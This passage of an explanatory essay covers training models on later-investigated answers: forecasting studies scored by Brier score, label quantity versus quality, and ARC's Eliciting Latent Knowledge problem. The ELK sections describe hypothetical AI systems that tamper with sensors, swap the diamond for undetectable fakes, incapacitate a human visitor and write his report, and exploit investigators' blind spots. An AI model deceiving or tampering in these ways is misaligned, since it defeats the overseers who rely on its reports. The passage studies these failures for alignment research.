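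Evans and colleagues also hid most of the slow judgments to imitate a cheaper dataset. When only about 3% of the training cases kept their slow judgments, the best model's error rose from 0.123 to 0.127. Quick judgments were therefore nearly as useful as slow ones for this purpose, probably because the two were so similar. Slow judgments were more accurate on average, but by less than Evans and colleagues had hoped, and a few minutes of searching is much less thorough than an appraiser's test or a visit to the garage.

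The researchers also acknowledge other problems. Many participants answered only a handful of questions, so differences in skill were hard to tell from chance. There were too few statements for the language models of 2018 to learn which ones people find difficult. The researchers conclude that the dataset is unlikely to be a good testing ground, and recommend a task that requires people to do more research and in which each bit of extra work improves the answer a little.

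They calculated that a model that always gave the professional fact-checkers' verdict with full confidence would have an error of 0.242, much worse than always predicting 50%. People who have researched a true statement for a few minutes may still give it only 65%. A prediction of 100% then has a squared error of 0.12, and a prediction of 50% has one of 0.02. A model that predicted people's average answer for true statements and their average answer for false ones had an error of 0.112, lower than any of the trained models. To predict these investigators well, a model must estimate both what is true and how uncertain they remained.

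### Scoring answers that events supply

Forecasting research has much larger datasets because the answers become known as events happen. For example, someone asks in March whether a government will fall by June, the model receives the news up to March, and by the end of June the outcome is known. People still have to record the outcome, but they seldom need to investigate much.

Such a question differs from the one about the diamond because in March there is no fact yet to discover. Even a perfect reading of the news supports only a probability, so researchers need a way to score probabilities against outcomes. The usual choice is the *Brier score*. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to an event, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then

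Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Forecasters get the best average Brier score by reporting the probability that the evidence supports. Lower scores are better. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, someone who says 70% will score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average. Saying 100% gives an average of 0.30, and saying 50% gives 0.25. Statisticians call the score *strictly proper* because every other forecast does worse on average than the true probability. The logarithmic loss used in ordinary supervised training is also strictly proper, but it has no upper limit, so one confident mistake can dominate a round of training. The Brier score of a yes-or-no question never exceeds 1.

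Researchers also separately measure *calibration*, the match between a model's stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated model gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them occur. The expected calibration error measures the average mismatch. Calibration alone is not enough, because a model that gives every event the same probability can be perfectly calibrated but useless.

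### What models gained from resolved questions

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, started with 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. They gave a 14-billion-parameter model each question along with news headlines from before a randomly chosen date, and used the Brier score as its reward. In a second round they added 100,000 automatically generated questions.

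On 1,265 new questions, the untrained model scored 0.215. Training on the first 10,000 questions improved this to 0.199. Training on the larger dataset and averaging seven forecasts per question gave the best result, 0.190, so more data may not account for all of the difference. The calibration error fell from 0.089 to 0.062. OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, scored 0.202 with a calibration error of 0.093.

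Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, wanted questions that a model could not get right half the time by guessing. Their example is who will become prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025, and the answer is Yulia Svyrydenko. They used language models to write about 745,000 such questions from 248,000 news articles, then filtered them down to 52,183.

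A correct answer given with confidence *q* scored 1 − (*q* − 1)², and a wrong one scored −*q*². With this reward alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of the questions. A correct answer at 10% confidence scored only 0.19, so the model gained little by searching for a likely name on a hard question. Chandak and colleagues added one point for every correct answer, and the share of "Unknown" fell to about 4%. Rewarding correct answers alone was worse, because the model became so overconfident that giving no answer would have earned a better Brier score.

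Their finished model has only 8 billion parameters, but on 302 test questions it had a better Brier score than a model with 120 billion. Several large models still named the right answer more often. Its calibration also improved on general knowledge and science questions that were not about the future, so the training partly taught it to match its confidence to its chances of being right more generally.

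The largest gains in the most recent work come with repeated forecasts of the same event. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, made 3,965 forecasting tasks from only 1,028 events by asking about each event on several dates. The model, GLM-4.5-Air, searched a news archive that contained nothing later than the forecast date. Because every forecast about an event has the same outcome, one recorded answer can train the model on the evidence available on several dates. Training on a single date per event lowered the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.668, and training on all the dates lowered it to 0.626. The extra benefit was greatest for forecasts made more than two weeks before the outcome.

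These scores look worse than those of Turtel and colleagues partly because many of the questions have more than two options. Ye and colleagues sum the squared errors over all options, so the worst possible score is 2 instead of 1.

| Work | Training questions | Test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | 10,000 from Polymarket and 100,000 generated | 1,265 from Polymarket | Brier 0.215 | Brier 0.190 |
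| Ye and colleagues | 1,028 events on 3,965 dates | 230 events, March to May 2026 | Brier 0.731, accuracy 41.6% | Brier 0.626, accuracy 50.5% |
| Ye and colleagues, second test | The same | 343 events from the FutureX benchmark | Brier 0.612, accuracy 51.3% | Brier 0.528, accuracy 57.9% |

A model can forecast better by finding better evidence or by drawing better conclusions from it. To separate the two, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that the model had found before and after training, and gave both sets to several models that could not search. The trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better than the untrained model's when both read the same articles. Giving the same model the articles found after training, instead of those found before, improved its score by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from how the model turned evidence into probabilities. Some of it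 did not depend on evidence, since the trained model's score was also 0.035 better when it saw only the question.

The quality of the information a model works from can still matter more than its training. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a 2026 guest post by the forecasting company Mantic, describes training the open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. Mantic scored it on a scale where always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. When the model had the company's research notes and forecasting tools, training raised its score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models Mantic tested. Without the notes and tools, training added about 3 points, and the model never reached the 38.6 it had scored with them before training.

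### When training makes a model too sure

Outcomes are always yes or no, and training on them can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning*, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90% after one form of training, many of them exactly 0% or 100%. A small change to the training method reduced that share to 7.9%.

The problem lay in how the method compares forecasts. For each question the model produces a group of forecasts, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely. The standard version of this method, group relative policy optimisation, also divides each difference from the average by the group's standard deviation. Ye and colleagues show that this changes the probability the model is aiming at. If *P*(*k*) is the probability of outcome *k* that the evidence supports, and *σ*(*k*) is the spread of the scores when *k* happens,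 the new target is roughly proportional to

*P*(*k*) / *σ*(*k*)

Suppose the right forecast is 90% and the model's forecasts vary between 89% and 91%. If the event happens, their Brier scores run from 0.0081 to 0.0121, a range of 0.004. If it doesn't happen, they run from 0.792 to 0.828, a range nine times as wide. Dividing the scores by their spread gives nine times as much relative weight to the cases where the event happens. This turns odds of 9 to 1 into 81 to 1, so training pushes the model's forecast toward almost 99%. The imbalance grows as the forecasts get closer to 100%.

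Omitting the division removes this distortion. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, this change improved the probabilities but did not significantly change how often the outcome the model rated most likely was right, so measuring only accuracy would have missed the fault. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that extreme forecasts are probably a sign that a model is no longer searching and reasoning properly, and suggests stopping the training early.

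### Keeping the outcome out of the input

All these gains depend on the model not having seen the outcome. Leaked answers can inflate test scores and also harm training. Chandak and colleagues found that over 40% of their selected questions contained the answer in their own text, despite instructions to avoid this. When they trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions, the model became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than training on 30,000 with only the leaked answers removed. *Curating the Future*, the 2026 version of the work, also reports that training directly on the generated questions lowers performance.

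Chandak and colleagues gave the model only news from at least a month before each outcome, taken from a fixed archive instead of a search engine. They also drew the test questions from different newspapers than the training questions, so that the model could not benefit from knowing one newspaper's habits. Turtel and colleagues dated every test forecast after the last outcome in the training set, and had another model look for headlines that revealed too much. They showed the model each training question only once, because on a second pass it could remember what had happened.

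Mantic's result is harder to interpret on this point because its training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, while its test questions come from a tournament in the second quarter of 2025. The test questions were new to the model, but a model that has learned how later events turned out may have an advantage in answering them. The company does not report how large that advantage might be.

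Asking about events that have not yet happened avoids the problem altogether. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that continually trains a model on such questions. The model searches for evidence, gives a probability, and receives its reward only after the outcome is known. The researchers trained it for eight consecutive days, saved a copy at the end of each day, and tested all the copies on the same 500 questions. The later copies were generally more accurate. Eight days is a short trial, and the method is inherently slow, since a prediction about an event a year away can't be scored for a year.

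### How the forecasters compare with people

AI forecasters now do about as well as strong human ones in some tournaments, but training on outcomes is not the main reason. In the Metaculus Cup, a leading forecasting competition, Mantic's system beat the participants' combined forecast and most of the professionals in autumn 2025. Mantic says the system used general-purpose language models that, as far as it knows, nobody had trained specifically for forecasting.

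Models trained on outcomes so far still do worse than large groups of people. On Turtel and colleagues' questions, Polymarket's prices had a Brier score of 0.151, clearly better than the trained model's 0.190. Ye and colleagues compared GLM-4.5-Air with a crowd on events from March to May 2026. The probability it gave the eventual outcome was, on a geometric average, about 48% of the crowd's before training and about 67% after. GLM-4.5-Air dates from July 2025 and was never among the strongest models, so this does not show how well a leading model of late 2026 would do with the same training.

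A model can be less accurate than the market and still make profitable bets against it. Turtel and colleagues simulated a bet on every test question, buying when the model's probability was higher than the price and selling when it was lower. With one-dollar contracts and a cent added for costs, the trained model made $52 and o1 made $39. The trades were only simulated, and too small to move a price, but the profits suggest that the trained model was right often enough when it disagreed with the market to be useful.

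The crowd's advantage also raises doubt about the premise that later answers train better models. A market price is a first judgment, made by many people before the outcome. On these questions, a model that had learned to copy the prices perfectly would have beaten the one trained on outcomes.

The reason is that a single outcome depends heavily on chance. Suppose a type of event has a 30% probability and the crowd always says 35%. Measured against the true probability, the crowd's squared error is 0.0025, while a single outcome, which is either 0 or 1, has an average squared error of 0.21. Averaging over *n* independent events of the same type divides the outcomes' error by *n* but leaves the crowd's bias unchanged, so outcomes become more accurate after about 84 events. First judgments from a good crowd may therefore train a better forecaster when there are few examples of each type, and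 outcomes should train a better one when there are many. None of these forecasting studies tested this by training the same model on both.

Part of the gains may come simply from correcting overconfidence, which a formula applied to the finished forecasts could also do, for instance by changing every 95% to 85%. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* recommends comparing that kind of correction with outcome training on the same data, model and computing budget. However, a correction that keeps the options in the same order could not produce the better ranking of outcomes that Ye and colleagues found, with accuracy up by nearly nine percentage points.

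### Outcomes that the model could not influence

The evidence for later answers is strongest where someone could eventually observe the outcome and the model could not affect it. The shopping chatbot could not make a television's screen sharper, and no forecasting model could change an election that took place before the model was trained. Training therefore always penalized a wrong answer, however persuasive it was.

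Both conditions can fail in ordinary use. If the insurer uses its model to choose which claims to investigate, a claim that the model classifies as honest may never receive an investigated answer. If the investigator sees the model's score before she starts, a high score may lead her to search harder or to interpret doubtful evidence as fraud, so the forecast helps produce the answer that confirms it. The insurer can prevent these failures by investigating some claims chosen at random and hiding the score until the investigator has recorded her conclusion.

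## Does the model learn what is true or what its investigators would conclude?

Training on later answers improved the shopping chatbot and several forecasting models. Those gains would look the same whether the model had become a direct translator, which reports the information it holds, or a simulator, which predicts what whoever recorded the answers would say.

Christiano and colleagues ask whether people can build a dataset that separates "correct" from "looks correct to a human". A dataset of people's first judgments cannot separate them, because a reporter that simulates the first observer fits those judgments perfectly. Labels from a better source would raise that simulator's loss whenever the footage misled people, which would favour the direct translator. But the reporter might learn to imitate the better source instead.

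### Four kinds of night in the vault

The appraiser is one such source. Suppose the predictor correctly works out what happens each night, and the appraiser writes "yes" unless she finds a sign of a copy. The nights then fall into four groups.

| What happens | Recorded answer | Direct translator | Simulator of the first observer | Simulator of the appraiser | Who gets a low loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
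| The first look is right | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | All three |
| The first look is wrong and the appraiser is right | No | No | Yes | No | Direct translator and simulator of the appraiser |
| The copy fools the appraiser too | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Both simulators |
| No investigation could tell | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Both simulators |

The direct translator cannot match the recorded answer better than the simulator of the appraiser does on any kind of night, because the recorded answer is the appraiser's conclusion.

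The last two rows look alike, but better equipment would help with only one of them. If the owner buys an instrument that detects the better copy, the appraiser will write "no" on those nights, and those nights will move to the second row. The direct translator will then do as well on them as the simulator of the appraiser, but no better.

The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") gives an extreme example of a deception that no test could expose. An AI secretly builds tiny machines that replace the objects in a room with fakes. If someone cracks a fake egg, the machines imitate the sound and quickly make a yolk.

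Even the direct translator may fail in such cases. *Is ELK enough?* considers a plan that tampers with every sensor, so that the readings are what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. A predictor might forecast those readings without working out where the diamond went. The direct translator would then have no information about the diamond's location to translate, and could answer "yes" wherever the diamond was.

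Sometimes the investigators know they cannot tell where the diamond is, for instance because a fire has destroyed the vault. If they drop the case, it has no effect on training. If they record "not enough evidence", as some fact-checkers do, the simulator of the appraiser learns to give that answer. A direct translator that reports the diamond's location would have a higher loss.

To see how much difference the appraiser's work makes, suppose that of 1,000 nights, 900 end with the diamond in place, 90 with a glass copy that she exposes, and 10 with a copy that fools her. Each reporter gives its own answer a probability of 99%, so its loss is 0.01 when that answer matches the recorded one and 4.6 when it doesn't.

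| Reporter | Average loss on first judgments | Average loss on investigated answers | The same, without the 10 nights that fool the appraiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Simulator of the first observer | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Simulator of the appraiser | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

When the training answers come from later investigation, the simulator of the first observer goes from the best-scoring reporter to by far the worst. The simulator of the appraiser now scores best. It slightly outscores the direct translator, but only because it reproduces the appraiser's mistakes. If she makes no mistakes, the two tie and the data don't favor either. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* compares the result to a coin flip.

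### Predicting an investigation that has not happened yet

It may seem that a model could not imitate the appraiser, because it never sees her evidence. But it can predict that evidence. The simulator of the appraiser considers each result *e* that her test might give, and how likely she would be to record the answer *y* after seeing it:

P(*y* | *x*, *q*) = Σ<sub>*e*</sub> P(*e* | *x*) × P(*y* | *x*, *e*, *q*)

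If the predictor has inferred that the stone on the pedestal is glass, the simulator predicts that it will fail the appraiser's test and answers "no". If the predictor has inferred that the copy is good enough to pass, the simulator predicts a pass and answers "yes". In both cases, the simulator uses the model's information about the stone only to predict the appraiser's result.

The Alignment Research Center raises this objection to a proposal that closely resembles later investigation. People would install a second set of sensors, such as extra cameras or microphones, and check their readings before labelling a case, but would not train the predictor on those readings. The objection is that the reporter would learn to predict all the readings and give the answer that a person would infer from them. This need not take much more computation than imitating someone who sees a single camera.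 The model might detect the extra sensors or infer their likely positions from what people have done before. It also doesn't need exact information about which sensors exist, since it can predict what a likely sensor would show and include that.

Choosing the appraiser's test at random would therefore make it harder, but not impossible, for the model to imitate her conclusions. The model could predict the result of each test she might use and weight it by how likely she is to use that test. Random tests would still be worthwhile because a copy made to pass one test may fail another.

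### Labels from people who know more

Christiano and colleagues consider three increasingly ambitious sources of labels. To keep the argument precise, they suppose that both the predictor and people reason with a *Bayes net*, a network of variables, such as "the camera is working" and "the screen shows a diamond", with arrows from each variable to those that depend on it. Given the values of some variables, one can calculate the probability of each value of the others. The predictor and people have different networks, and a human simulator uses the human network.

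The first source is the trusted operator mentioned earlier, who tries to fool the observers and then labels the footage. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator considers numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9. An observer happens to think of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that all is well. Imitating this observer gives the wrong answer, while the direct translator gives the right one if the predictor has noticed the trick.

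The counterexample is a reporter that imitates a more patient observer, who checks all hundred weaknesses. This observer would find number 9, because the operator's trick relies only on things that people understand. The reporter goes wrong only when the predictor also misses the trick, and then the direct translator goes wrong too. Training on the operator's labels therefore never favours the direct translator over this reporter. The difference appears only after training, when the vault's AI does something that no person could have thought of. For instance, it might corrupt the camera's memory using a property of transistors that people don't know about.

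An appraiser is a better source than an operator in this respect, because she can discover that the stone is glass without understanding the attack. She can therefore correctly label even a trick that no person could devise. On a night when such a trick is used, a reporter that only checks the footage for known weaknesses would answer "yes" and incur a high loss. If the training data include such nights, training on the results of later investigation penalizes even the most patient simulator of the first observer, but it does not penalize a reporter that predicts the result of the appraiser's test.

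The second source is people who have learned more about the world. AI assistants could help them form and test new hypotheses much faster than scientists do now. Several proposals aim to make such assistants trustworthy by training them only on tasks that people can keep splitting until a person can check each part directly. This may not work, but Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that it does. The operator could then use and label attacks based on the new knowledge, and a reporter that reasons with the old human knowledge would get them wrong.

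Training a neural network may take less computation than discovering the same regularities through anything resembling science. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives this as a counterexample to relying on answers from the best-informed people. It compares a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that could also explain why each protein folds as it does. The second might take far more computation to train. The paper seeks a solution that needs only slightly more computation than training the AI without one. Within that budget, the best-informed people may still understand less than the predictor, the AI being questioned. A reporter, the system that answers the questions, would fit all their labels if it imitated those people, but it would miss an attack that relies on what they don't understand.

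Christiano and colleagues don't prove that science is less efficient in this way. They allow that someone might show that groups of people can learn anything a neural network can learn from data, which would undermine the counterexample. The comparison is also less discouraging for the appraiser, because testing a stone takes much less knowledge than explaining how a thief replaced it.

### Ontology mismatch

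The third source removes the difference in efficiency. If training finds better models of the world than science does, people could adopt the model that training finds. A speculative method called *imitative generalisation* would search through possible changes to how people picture the world. It would score each change by estimating how well people could predict the footage if they accepted it, then subtracting a penalty if they find the change implausible. People would then adopt the highest-scoring change and use it to operate the vault and label the results.

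The problem is that the best model of the world may not represent diamonds. A model's *ontology* is the set of things it represents, such as stones, rooms and thieves. An *ontology mismatch* occurs when the AI's model and the human one represent different things. For instance, a predictor might represent only atoms, while people think in terms of solid objects. It might also make long-term predictions from patterns in society without representing what any individual believes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about a messier case, in which the model's calculations don't correspond to any concept people would recognise.

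People who adopted such a model could predict the footage very well, but they might no longer know how to use the model to answer "Is the diamond in the vault?" A search could also keep the word "diamond" but change what it refers to. That would be worse if nobody noticed, because people would go on labelling cases with the word after its meaning had changed.

People might still be able to recognise which parts of a model correspond to familiar things, even if its rules would have been very hard for them to discover. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens who are simulating our universe give us the code. Discovering the rules in that code on our own might have taken tens of thousands of years, but once we could run it and watch ourselves, we might recognise the parts that correspond to people and tables within a few years. However, nobody has described a way to recognise the right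 correspondence in every model, or to turn that recognition into a training target. Without such a method, people are again choosing between reporters by whether the answers look right to them.

An appraiser avoids part of this problem because she can test the stone and write "glass" in ordinary language, without adopting the predictor's ontology. Her answers keep their meaning however strange the predictor becomes. The mismatch still affects the reporter, which has to find whatever in the predictor's calculations corresponds to the stone. Her labels are consistent with a reporter that has found this, but also with one that has found only what corresponds to her verdict.

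### Is direct translation easier to learn?

When two reporters fit the data equally well, training may still favour one of them. One objection to the argument so far is that it should favour the direct translator, because that reporter is simpler. The direct translator needs a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, while the human simulator needs the concepts and all the relationships between them, since it has to reason as a person would. The difference would be greater if the reporter answered questions only about diamonds, because the direct translator would then need very few definitions.

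Christiano and colleagues answer that the simulator's complexity depends on how people think, while the translator's also depends on how the predictor works. They illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and all other cells are dead at the next step.

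Suppose a predictor models this world cell by cell. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in large areas of the grid, and they explain those counts in terms of objects. One of these objects consists of five cells and moves diagonally. To determine whether it is in a particular place, the direct translator needs the exact pattern of cells, while the human simulator needs only people's rules for such objects, like how fast they move and what happens when they collide.

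The five-cell pattern is easy to store. If the object had 100,000 cells, the translator would need a description about 20,000 times as long, but "moves diagonally" would be no longer than before. Direct translation can therefore be simpler than simulation when the predictor works with something close to human concepts, and more complicated when it works at a much finer level. Finding out which case applies to a real model takes experiments.

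Later investigation also affects the comparison by making people's conclusions more complicated to imitate. To imitate the appraiser, a reporter must represent her visit, her instruments and how she interprets them, as well as the reasoning of someone who watches the footage. More varied investigations would add to this. The added complexity favours the direct translator, but perhaps only slightly, because a predictor that forecasts events in a world full of people probably already represents what they do, and a reporter that shares the predictor's calculations could reuse those representations. Developers could also penalise complicated reporters during training, though Christiano and colleagues find counterexamples to that as well.

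### Would a simulator of very thorough investigators be good enough?

Someone might still be satisfied with a reporter that predicts what investigators would conclude. If an insurer's investigators are right in 99 cases out of 100, a reporter that predicts their conclusions perfectly is also right in 99 out of 100. It would be much more useful than a model trained on the adjusters' first impressions. The insurer could also ask it what a thorough investigation would have found about claims that nobody will ever investigate.

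This is a good reply for ordinary claims, but the investigators' average accuracy is misleading when something selects the cases in which they would be wrong. The vault's AI does this because it searches for actions whose results people will approve of.

Suppose the search considers 10,000 plans. Most protect the diamond 98% of the time, so the simulator of the appraiser gives "yes" a probability of 98%. Ten plans replace the diamond with a copy that is certain to pass her test, and for these the simulator gives "yes" a probability of 100%. The simulator is wrong about only one plan in a thousand, but the search picks one of those ten because they score highest. With the direct translator, the ten plans would score close to zero, and the search would choose a plan that protects the diamond.

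Christiano and colleagues raise this kind of concern when they briefly consider a person who visits the vault and writes a report. In the worst case, the AI incapacitates the visitor and writes the report itself. The simulator would rate that plan highly too, because the recorded answer would be "yes". An insurer faces a milder version of this problem when fraudsters learn which stories pass an investigation. It is milder because the fraudsters learn slowly and from few examples, and the investigators can change their methods in response.

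Questions about investigations that nobody carries out raise a different difficulty. The Alignment Research Center discusses training a model to predict any sensor's reading from a description of the sensor. All the training examples come from real sensors, so if the model can tell that a described sensor does not exist, it may conclude that something odd has happened to the dataset, and its prediction could be meaningless. The right answer is also unclear if the AI hunts for sensors and tampers with those it finds. The AI would have tampered with the described sensor too if that sensor had existed, so the false reading is arguably the correct prediction. Similarly, a perfect prediction of what the appraiser would have found could be a prediction of how the AI would have deceived her.

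People could make the investigations more thorough by having another AI design the tests. But a test might cause the problem it appears to reveal. The AI could propose an experiment that tampers with a vault's camera when the camera had been showing the truth. One possible safeguard assumes that exposing an existing trick is quicker than staging a new one. People would then be suspicious of a vault only if a short series of actions made it look wrong.

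The Alignment Research Center gives a formula for a case where this fails. An AI that spends 10*N* + 100 steps tampering leaves a trick that takes *N* steps to expose. A trick that took 200 steps to set up can be exposed in 10, but one that took 2,100 steps needs 200, which is longer than it would take to stage a simple trick in an untouched vault. The vault with the most elaborate deception would therefore look the least suspicious.

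A model that predicts what thorough investigators would conclude is therefore good enough when the investigators can gather evidence that nobody has tampered with, and when nothing is searching for their blind spots. Many uses of a question-answering model meet both conditions, but they are not both met when an AI chooses its own plans and is rewarded if the model answers "yes".

### How likely is any of this?

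The counterexamples describe things that could happen, and most of them sound far-fetched. That is a consequence of how Christiano and colleagues work. They describe their method as a game between a *builder* and a *breaker*:

- The builder proposes a way to train the reporter.
- The breaker describes a world in which it might fail.
- The builder says how a good reporter would behave there.
- The breaker describes a bad reporter that the training could produce instead.

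The builder can object that the world is inconsistent or that the training would not produce the bad reporter, but not that the world is unlikely.

The breaker's case also has to be one in which the reporter understands the question but gives a plainly wrong answer, while the model shows the signs, described earlier, of knowing the right one. The question of whether a slowly repaired chair is still the same chair would not count, because no answer to it is plainly wrong.

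The researchers give two reasons for such a strict test. First, a training method that depends on people catching an AI's mistakes might work until the AI surpasses them and then fail with little warning. Second, testing an idea against an imaginary world is much quicker than building and training a model. This kind of testing does produce counterexamples quickly. When the Alignment Research Center invited proposals soon after the 2021 report, it received 197. It gave prizes to 32 that got past the counterexamples published so far, and described new counterexamples to the main approaches among them.

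None of this shows how likely training on investigated answers is to produce a simulator. The Alignment Research Center says it claims only that the failures are possible. Christiano's estimate of perhaps 50% was for the chance that a worst-case solution exists, not the chance that training produces a simulator. He and his colleagues also accept that the simplest strategy, training on questions that people can answer confidently, might work in practice.

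The worst case matters little to someone choosing between first judgments and investigated answers. In the table of nights, the two kinds of answer differ only when the appraiser overrules the first observer, and her answer then favours the direct translator unless she has mistaken a real diamond for a copy. Investigated answers are therefore the better choice as long as such mistakes are much rarer than her corrections.

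The worst case matters much more to someone who plans to let a powerful AI act whenever its reporter answers "yes". The lack of an estimate doesn't make failure unlikely. Real models are messier than Bayes nets, but Christiano and colleagues suspect that this would only postpone the problem. As a deliberate caricature, they suggest that a method that works for a tidy predictor with up to a billion parameters might work for a realistic one with up to a trillion. If so, success with a small model would be weak evidence about a much larger one.

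## How do the number and accuracy of the answers affect what is learned?

The appraiser's mistakes push training towards a reporter that predicts her verdicts. The strength of this effect depends on the number of mistakes, which in turn depends on the size of the dataset and the care taken over each answer. The budget limits both, since an insurer could perhaps collect first judgments on ten other claims for the price of one full investigation.

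### Many cheap answers or a few accurate ones

Mallen and Belrose (2024) measured this trade-off in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They priced an accurate answer at one dollar and a *weak label*, an answer that is wrong fairly often, at ten cents. The prices were fictitious because the work is aimed at problems where one accurate answer costs far more than a dollar.

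The tasks were yes-or-no versions of standard language tests, such as judging whether a proposed answer to a science question is right. The accurate answers came from the tests' answer keys. The weak labels came from a small language model, Qwen-1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, after some training on each task. A larger model, Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters, learned from the weak labels and then from the accurate answers. The table shows the results for the best mix at each budget, averaged over three tasks on which guessing would score 50%.

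| Budget | Accuracy | Accuracy with two worked examples in each prompt | Best share of weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 63% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 75% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 84% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 88% | 0% |

Mallen and Belrose distinguish three regimes, including one for small budgets and one for large budgets. With a small budget, quantity matters most. For example, $65 buys either 65 accurate answers or 650 weak labels, and even 650 weak labels are too few for the model to learn all it could from such labels. With a large budget, quality matters most, because the developer can afford enough accurate answers to train the model fully without weak labels.

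Between the two, a mixture works best. The weak labels first move the model in roughly the right direction, but each further dollar spent on them helps less, until the money is better spent on accurate answers. With a budget of 257 dollars, a 90% share of weak labels means roughly 1,280 weak labels and 128 accurate answers, with about half the money spent on each kind.

The boundaries between the regimes aren't sharp. At a budget of 1,025 dollars, the best mix still included some weak labels. They took up only about 4% of the money, but two variants of the training method reached the same 82% with 90% weak labels. In an average over five tasks instead of three, accurate answers alone became the best choice at about this budget. The pattern changed little when Mallen and Belrose varied the price of the weak labels. Mixing had less of an advantage when a better model produced the weak labels,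 because those labels were more effective on their own.

Larger models needed fewer accurate answers. Mallen and Belrose repeated the experiment on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, with weak labels that were 70.2% accurate. Training on 256 or 1,024 accurate answers did not reliably bring out the knowledge in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but it brought out most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with only ten examples, the smallest training set that OpenAI's service accepted, so no budget was small enough to make weak labels worthwhile. Mallen and Belrose caution that OpenAI's earlier training of the model, or the way its service works, may explain part of this result.

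These results are about bringing out knowledge that a model already has. A few dozen answers can improve a model's answers to unrelated questions only if it had already learned most of the subject. A model that has never learned what traces a staged accident leaves would need many more examples. Mallen and Belrose did not test answers that were more than 99% accurate. Above that level, accuracy might matter more, because accurate answers settle the borderline cases, or less, because the model may already have a clear idea of the task.

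*Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors* (2026) measures a similar trade-off for labels on map images. On one dataset, FLAIR-2, accurate labels stopped being the better purchase when they cost on average 3.0 times as much as flawed ones, with a range of 2.3 to more than 4 times depending on the model. At the tenfold price difference that Mallen and Belrose assumed, a developer with that dataset would do better to buy the flawed labels.

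*How Many Labels Does a Language Need?* (2026) used labeled news articles in other African languages as the cheap data for training a simple model to sort articles by topic. With these articles, 25 to 100 labels in the target language were worth several times as many without them. Beyond a few hundred target-language labels, the added articles reduced accuracy, and the paper recommends dropping them. Their labels were less relevant rather than wrong, but the change from raising accuracy to reducing it resembles the change between budgets in the table.

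A developer can also decide case by case which answers to pay for. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) gives each case a probability of receiving each type of label, and chooses the probabilities that make the final estimate least noisy for the expected cost. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) uses an AI model to label the cases where its confidence is high and sends the others to experts, while keeping the overall error rate below a chosen limit. On one set of articles, this saved about 14% of the expert labels with a GPT model and 8% with Claude. Sending each article to whichever of the two models suited it better saved about 42%.

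A limit on the overall error rate does not control how the errors are distributed across cases. That distribution can affect what a model learns from the answers more than the number of errors does.

### Random slips and systematic errors

Suppose the insurer's investigators get 500 claims wrong out of 10,000. If the mistakes happen because tired people occasionally tick the wrong box, they are spread over all kinds of claim, and the recorded answer is right about 95% of the time for each kind. The model does best by giving the right answer a probability of 95%, so it still ranks the right answer highest.

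In another version, all 500 mistakes concern flood damage. A faulty moisture test makes recent damage look old, so the investigators wrongly conclude in 500 of 600 flood claims that the damage was there before the policy began. The overall error rate is again 5%, but 83% of the answers for flood claims are wrong. A model that can recognise a flood claim from the file will learn to answer that the damage was there before the policy began.

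The first kind of mistake is a random slip and the second is a *systematic error*, a mistake that someone could predict from the case itself. More data helps correct for slips but reinforces systematic errors. If each answer has a 10% chance of being a slip, the majority of three answers to similar cases is wrong 2.8% of the time, and the majority of nine only 0.09%. With the faulty test, every further flood claim raises the probability that the model assigns to the wrong answer.

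Random slips do some damage that averaging doesn't remove. In the example of the 10,000 insurance claims, 4.8% were fraudulent. If investigators misjudge 5% of honest claims and 5% of fraudulent ones, they record fraud in 9.3% of cases:

0.048 × 0.95 + 0.952 × 0.05 ≈ 0.093

The model's preferred answer for an ordinary claim is still "honest", but it will estimate the fraud rate at nearly twice its true value, however many claims it learns from. An insurer that knows how often its investigators make mistakes can correct the estimate by calculating (0.093 − 0.05) / 0.90, which gives 4.8%. It can measure the investigators' error rate by having other people reinvestigate a random sample of claims.

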